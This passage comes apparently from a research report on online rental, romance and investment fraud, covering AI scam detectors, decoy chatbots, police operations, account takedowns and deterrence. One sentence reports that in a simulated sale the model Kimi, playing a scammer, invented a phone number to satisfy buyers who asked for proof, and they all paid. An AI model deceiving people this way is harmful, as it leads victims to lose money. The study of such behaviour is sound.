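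The choice of model matters too. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested the advice five models gave renters at each step of 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. The share of scams in which a model advised the renter to check, beware or stop ranged from 0 to 96.3 per cent. Some models warned the renter but misidentified the problem. If the landlord is genuine and only the payment account is false, a renter who checks the landlord's identity could be reassured and pay.

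Scam detectors should raise fewer false alarms if they combine evidence from the conversation and the payment. A messaging app usually has access only to the conversation, while a bank has access only to the payment. Google (2025) announced a pilot with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut in which Android warns anyone who opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. Few people do this for a legitimate reason, so even a simple rule should cause few false alarms.

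Software that detects cloned voices or swapped faces has the same problem with rare events, and it must work on compressed calls while the victim is under pressure. Noise removal and beauty filters also alter genuine calls, which may cause false alarms.

### Decoys and training

Chatbots that pose as victims waste little of a fraudster's money when his side of the chat is automated too. They may be more useful for finding the accounts he uses. A good chatbot costs about $1.20 a week by the earlier estimate, so running 100 decoys for three weeks would cost $360. If one of them got a fraudster to reveal a mule account and the bank closed it, he would lose an account that cost him $1,000 in the earlier invented example. Fraudsters could respond by demanding a small payment before giving out a valuable account. Banks would also need to check each account before closing it, since its owner may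 be another victim.

Training people to recognise fakes has helped little so far, but the warnings given to the secretaries in the phone experiment suggest that simple rules about what to do work better. The choice of rule matters. Squire's simulated buyers who would pay once the seller offered some reassurance, such as splitting the fee, did so in 92 per cent of the chats in which the seller kept selling. Those who wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person paid in only 21 per cent. But in 16 chats Kimi met that demand with an invented phone number, and the buyer paid every time. A rule of paying only when the furniture arrives works whatever the seller says, provided the buyer keeps to it, but the experiment cannot show how many people would.

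Adnan and colleagues asked people about the team's detector before and after they used it. Afterwards, participants reported more trust in the detector and more confidence in themselves. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether users avoided more scams. Extra confidence could do harm if a victim takes the lack of a warning as proof that her new friend is genuine.

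## Arrests, account removals and relocation

An arrest can stop a fraudster for years, whereas filters and warnings leave him free to try again the next day. But arrests are slow, and most online fraudsters live outside the victim's country, so police forces increasingly run joint operations, often with technology companies that can close accounts in any country.

### Two operations in 2026

Britain's National Crime Agency hosted Joint Disruption Week in London in early October. Martin (2026), in *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’*, reports that 15 law enforcement agencies and 15 technology companies took part. Police in Ghana and Nigeria arrested or detained 28 people, 19 of them at a compound in Sasaabi, outside Accra. Ghanaian police also identified 117 trafficking victims, who were waiting to return to Nigeria, and 89 scam victims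 who had lost about $8.3 million. The scam victims' average loss was about $93,000, compared with about $5,500 for victims counted in INTERPOL's African figures. Either these compounds targeted richer people or investigators traced the largest losses first.

Technology companies removed more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups in what the Justice Department (2026) called the largest takedown of its kind in the region. Meta gives the same figure for Facebook and Instagram alone, so the total probably includes few removals by other companies.

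Officials disagreed about how many people the police had arrested in Ghana. *Ghana-US operation arrests 130 suspects over alleged $10 million internet fraud* (Addamah, 2026) reports that the FBI's director announced 130 arrests, a figure that included people whom traffickers had allegedly forced to work. *Operation Blackout* (2026), a Ghanaian news report, gives the local authorities' early count as eight arrests and 120 rescues. The Justice Department later reported 19 arrests and 117 rescues. The three counts cover roughly the same number of people but differ in how many of them officials regarded as criminals.

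INTERPOL's Operation Jackal IV ran from November 2025 to June 2026 against Black Axe and similar groups. INTERPOL's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* (2026) reports that 22 countries took part and identified 263 suspects. Police in South Africa made 39 of the 58 arrests and police in Argentina made 17. The other 20 countries, which included Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, made the remaining two.

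INTERPOL said that more West African groups now use sextortion against minors, some as young as 14, and that some groups buy services such as money laundering from outside suppliers, often through the dark web. Police in Argentina identified 196 people in a network suspected of providing website domains and money laundering to West African groups.

### What arrests achieve

These operations recover little money. INTERPOL also mentions a case in Romania, which was not one of the 22 countries. Police there broke up an investment scam that had taken an estimated €143 million. They seized about €330,000 in cash and cryptocurrency, 0.2 per cent of that sum, as well as six properties and some watches. Joint Disruption Week identified more than $11 million that companies might be able to freeze, but an FBI official called identifying assets "the easy part".

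Closing accounts may do more damage. South African police blocked 257 bank accounts linked to a romance and investment fraud network. The mule supplier whom Agari called Beta passed on about 150 accounts in four years, so at that rate he would have needed nearly seven years to replace them.

There is less evidence that arrests have reduced fraud overall. Police made 75 arrests in five days during the first Jackal operation, in September 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *75 Arrested in Crackdown on West-African Cybercrime Gangs*. They made about 300 during Jackal III in 2024, when an INTERPOL director still called the volume of West African fraud "alarming and increasing". Fraud might have grown faster without the arrests, but the arrest totals do not show whether it would have, since they depend mainly on how many officers each country assigns. An arrested fraudster may also return to fraud,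 as the lieutenant in the London lottery fraud did.

The chance of arrest seems to be low. When Meta removed 63,000 Nigerian accounts in 2024, it tied about 2,500 of them to some 20 people, or 125 accounts each. At that rate, the 3.7 million removals in October would correspond to about 30,000 people. Police arrested or detained 28, roughly one in a thousand. This estimate is crude because the ratio comes from one group and the West African police also make arrests throughout the year. American prosecutors add some risk. The Justice Department (2026) counts more than 800 defendants in over 400 scam cases since March, but these come from all over the world.

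An invented example shows why such odds deter few people. Suppose a Yahoo Boy makes $2,000 a year from fraud, while a lawful job would pay him $18 a month, or $216 a year. He reckons a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $5,000. Fraud earns him $1,784 more than the job, so on money alone he should stop only if his yearly chance of conviction is above 36 per cent. If a chatbot doubles his income from fraud, that threshold rises to 76 per cent. Research on other crimes generally finds that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does, so many prosecutions with light sentences would probably deter more fraud than a few with severe ones.

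### How much account removals hurt

According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day. At that pace, removing 3.7 million accounts takes less than eight hours. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Meta probably removes many fake accounts before anyone uses them, while a working fraudster's account has contacts and conversations in progress.

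Most of the removed accounts must still have been cheap. An account set up with a bought identity might cost $85, and replacing 3.7 million of those would cost about $315 million. That is almost two thirds of the losses INTERPOL reported for all African cybercrime in 2025, and far more than fraudsters could afford to spend on accounts.

The timing of an account removal matters more to an operator than the price of a new account. An operator who loses his account during first contact loses all the targets he was still sorting through, but he keeps any he has already moved to WhatsApp, as compound workers do with their best targets early on.

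Meta's removals in South-East Asia have grown very quickly. It removed 59,000 accounts, pages and groups in a pilot in December 2025 and more than 150,000 accounts in March 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) reports a figure of 1.4 million for June. The number of fraudsters cannot have grown nearly that fast, so the totals mostly reflect how hard Meta looked and what it counted.

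There is no direct evidence of how fast removed accounts come back. EconoTimes' *Meta Removed 1.8 Million Suspected Sextortion Accounts in West Africa* (2026) cites a Fox Business report that Meta removed 1.8 million accounts in Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire within three months. The 2024 removals did not end sextortion there, but the later accounts could belong to the same people, to newcomers or to fraudsters Meta had missed. Meta could help settle this by publishing how many new accounts appear within a month on the devices used for removed accounts.

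Meta loses income when it turns away a paying advertiser, but almost none when it removes a fraudster's free account. Martin cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta disputes the figure. It says it wants verified advertisers to provide 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent.

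### Groups that move

Police pressure in one country can push a fraud network into another. American prosecutors allege that a fake investment scheme moved to Madagascar in 2025 after raids in Cambodia (Greig, 2026, *US indicts Malaysian national after Madagascar scam operation uncovered*). FBI agents gained access to more than 3,000 devices in August 2026 and matched victims' reports to compounds in the capital. But Madagascar sent many suspects to China before the Americans had finished investigating. Fifteen workers who say they were trafficked are believed to be in a local jail.

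Foreign-run compounds have also appeared in West Africa. ADF Magazine reports that Nigerian police arrested nearly 1,000 suspects in Abuja and Lagos in late 2024 and early 2025, including 177 Chinese nationals. The UN's drugs and crime office describes Africa as a refuge for criminals fleeing crackdowns in South-East Asia. The head of Nigeria's anti-fraud agency, the EFCC, says foreigners use the country's reputation for fraud as cover. The supply of low-paid English-speaking staff may attract them as much as either factor. In August 2025 Nigeria deported more than 100 people after their convictions, 60 of them Chinese. Deportation removes the managers, but the Nigerians they trained remain and may use what they learned.

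The evidence that Nigerian groups have moved to Ghana is weaker. Ezeh (2026), in *NAPTIP receives 105 Nigerians rescued from cybercrime syndicates in Ghana*, reports on workers returned to Nigeria's anti-trafficking agency after the October raids. The rescues show that networks take Nigerians to Ghana, which is easy because West Africans can generally enter neighbouring countries without a visa. They do not show that the networks left Nigeria to escape the police. Recruiters may instead take workers abroad because people are easier to control far from their families. Court files could help to separate the two explanations if they showed where the organisers had worked before.

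### Fewer people to raid

The operation in Ghana involved 136 people, counting those arrested and those trafficked. If chatbots did most of their work, a network might need ten or fifteen people, who could work from separate flats. Police would have no crowded building to find and fewer phones to search. Fewer people would suffer in compounds, but investigators would lose the testimony of trafficked workers, who are some of their best witnesses.

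Replacing operators does little to protect a fraud network's suppliers. Launderers still leave bank records, such as those of one account in Jackal IV that moved €845,000 through 560 transactions. Suppliers also serve many customers, so arresting one can disrupt several networks at once. INTERPOL's second trend therefore helps police, because a small group that pays others to launder its money depends on people outside its circle of trust.

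American authorities have begun to focus on such suppliers. In September 2026 they acted against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run online marketplace for scammers, and restrained $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). But sellers can move, as many did after Telegram closed Huione Guarantee in 2025. The June operation in South-East Asia also disabled thousands of Starlink satellite internet kits, which can take a remote compound offline. Disabling Starlink kits would do little against a Yahoo Boy in Lagos, who uses the same mobile network as his neighbours.

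Automation may also create records that help investigators. A company that runs a chatbot for a fraudster may hold his instructions, his payment details and messages to hundreds of victims, whereas a human operator's conversations may be spread over dozens of phones. OpenAI has found a scam centre's staff schedules and workers' debts in such records. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies in Joint Disruption Week but does not report what it contributed.

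These records are most useful against careless fraudsters, because careful ones can pay with someone else's card or run an open-weight model on a computer they control. Police would have to find that computer, but it could contain every conversation the network had. The London lottery case grew from one such set of records.

### Prevention in West Africa

*Factors influencing involvement in cyber-frauds in west Africa* recommends more economic aid, more teaching about fraud and more enforcement. Its interviews cannot show how many people any of these measures would keep out of fraud.

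Jobs can deter fraud by narrowing the gap between lawful pay and fraud income. In the invented example, a job at $100 a month would reduce the yearly gain from fraud to $800, and a 16 per cent chance of conviction would then cancel that gain. Jobs and policing therefore reinforce each other. But $100 is more than five times the wage on offer in Barragan's Lagos suburb, and if a fraudster's takings doubled, it would again take a much higher chance of conviction to deter them. Job schemes probably have the best chance with people who have not yet earned anything from fraud.

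General schooling does not seem to keep people out of fraud. Nine in ten of the 50 convicted romance fraudsters in Soares and Lazarus's study were students or graduates. Lessons about the harm to victims would have to compete with the influence of parents and friends who, according to the interviews, treat fraud as a normal occupation. Warnings about false job offers may work better, since recruits would want to avoid being held captive.

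Prosecution has the most direct evidence, although it mostly measures enforcement activity. Addamah reports that an INTERPOL operation announced in February 2026 led to 651 arrests in 16 African countries. An earlier operation, described in INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation*, was part of a programme funded by Britain's foreign ministry, with support from a project of the European Union and the Council of Europe. This reliance on foreign funding makes African enforcement vulnerable to the aid cuts that the interview study warns about. ADF Magazine reports that many African countries are still writing their cybercrime laws.

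Funding for investigators and forensic laboratories would help local police build cases against chairmen and launderers, whom raids often miss. The treatment of recruits also affects these cases, because those who expect prison have little reason to testify against the people who held them. Nigerian courts have jailed trainees who said they could not leave their hustle kingdom, while Ghana's authorities sent similar people home as victims.
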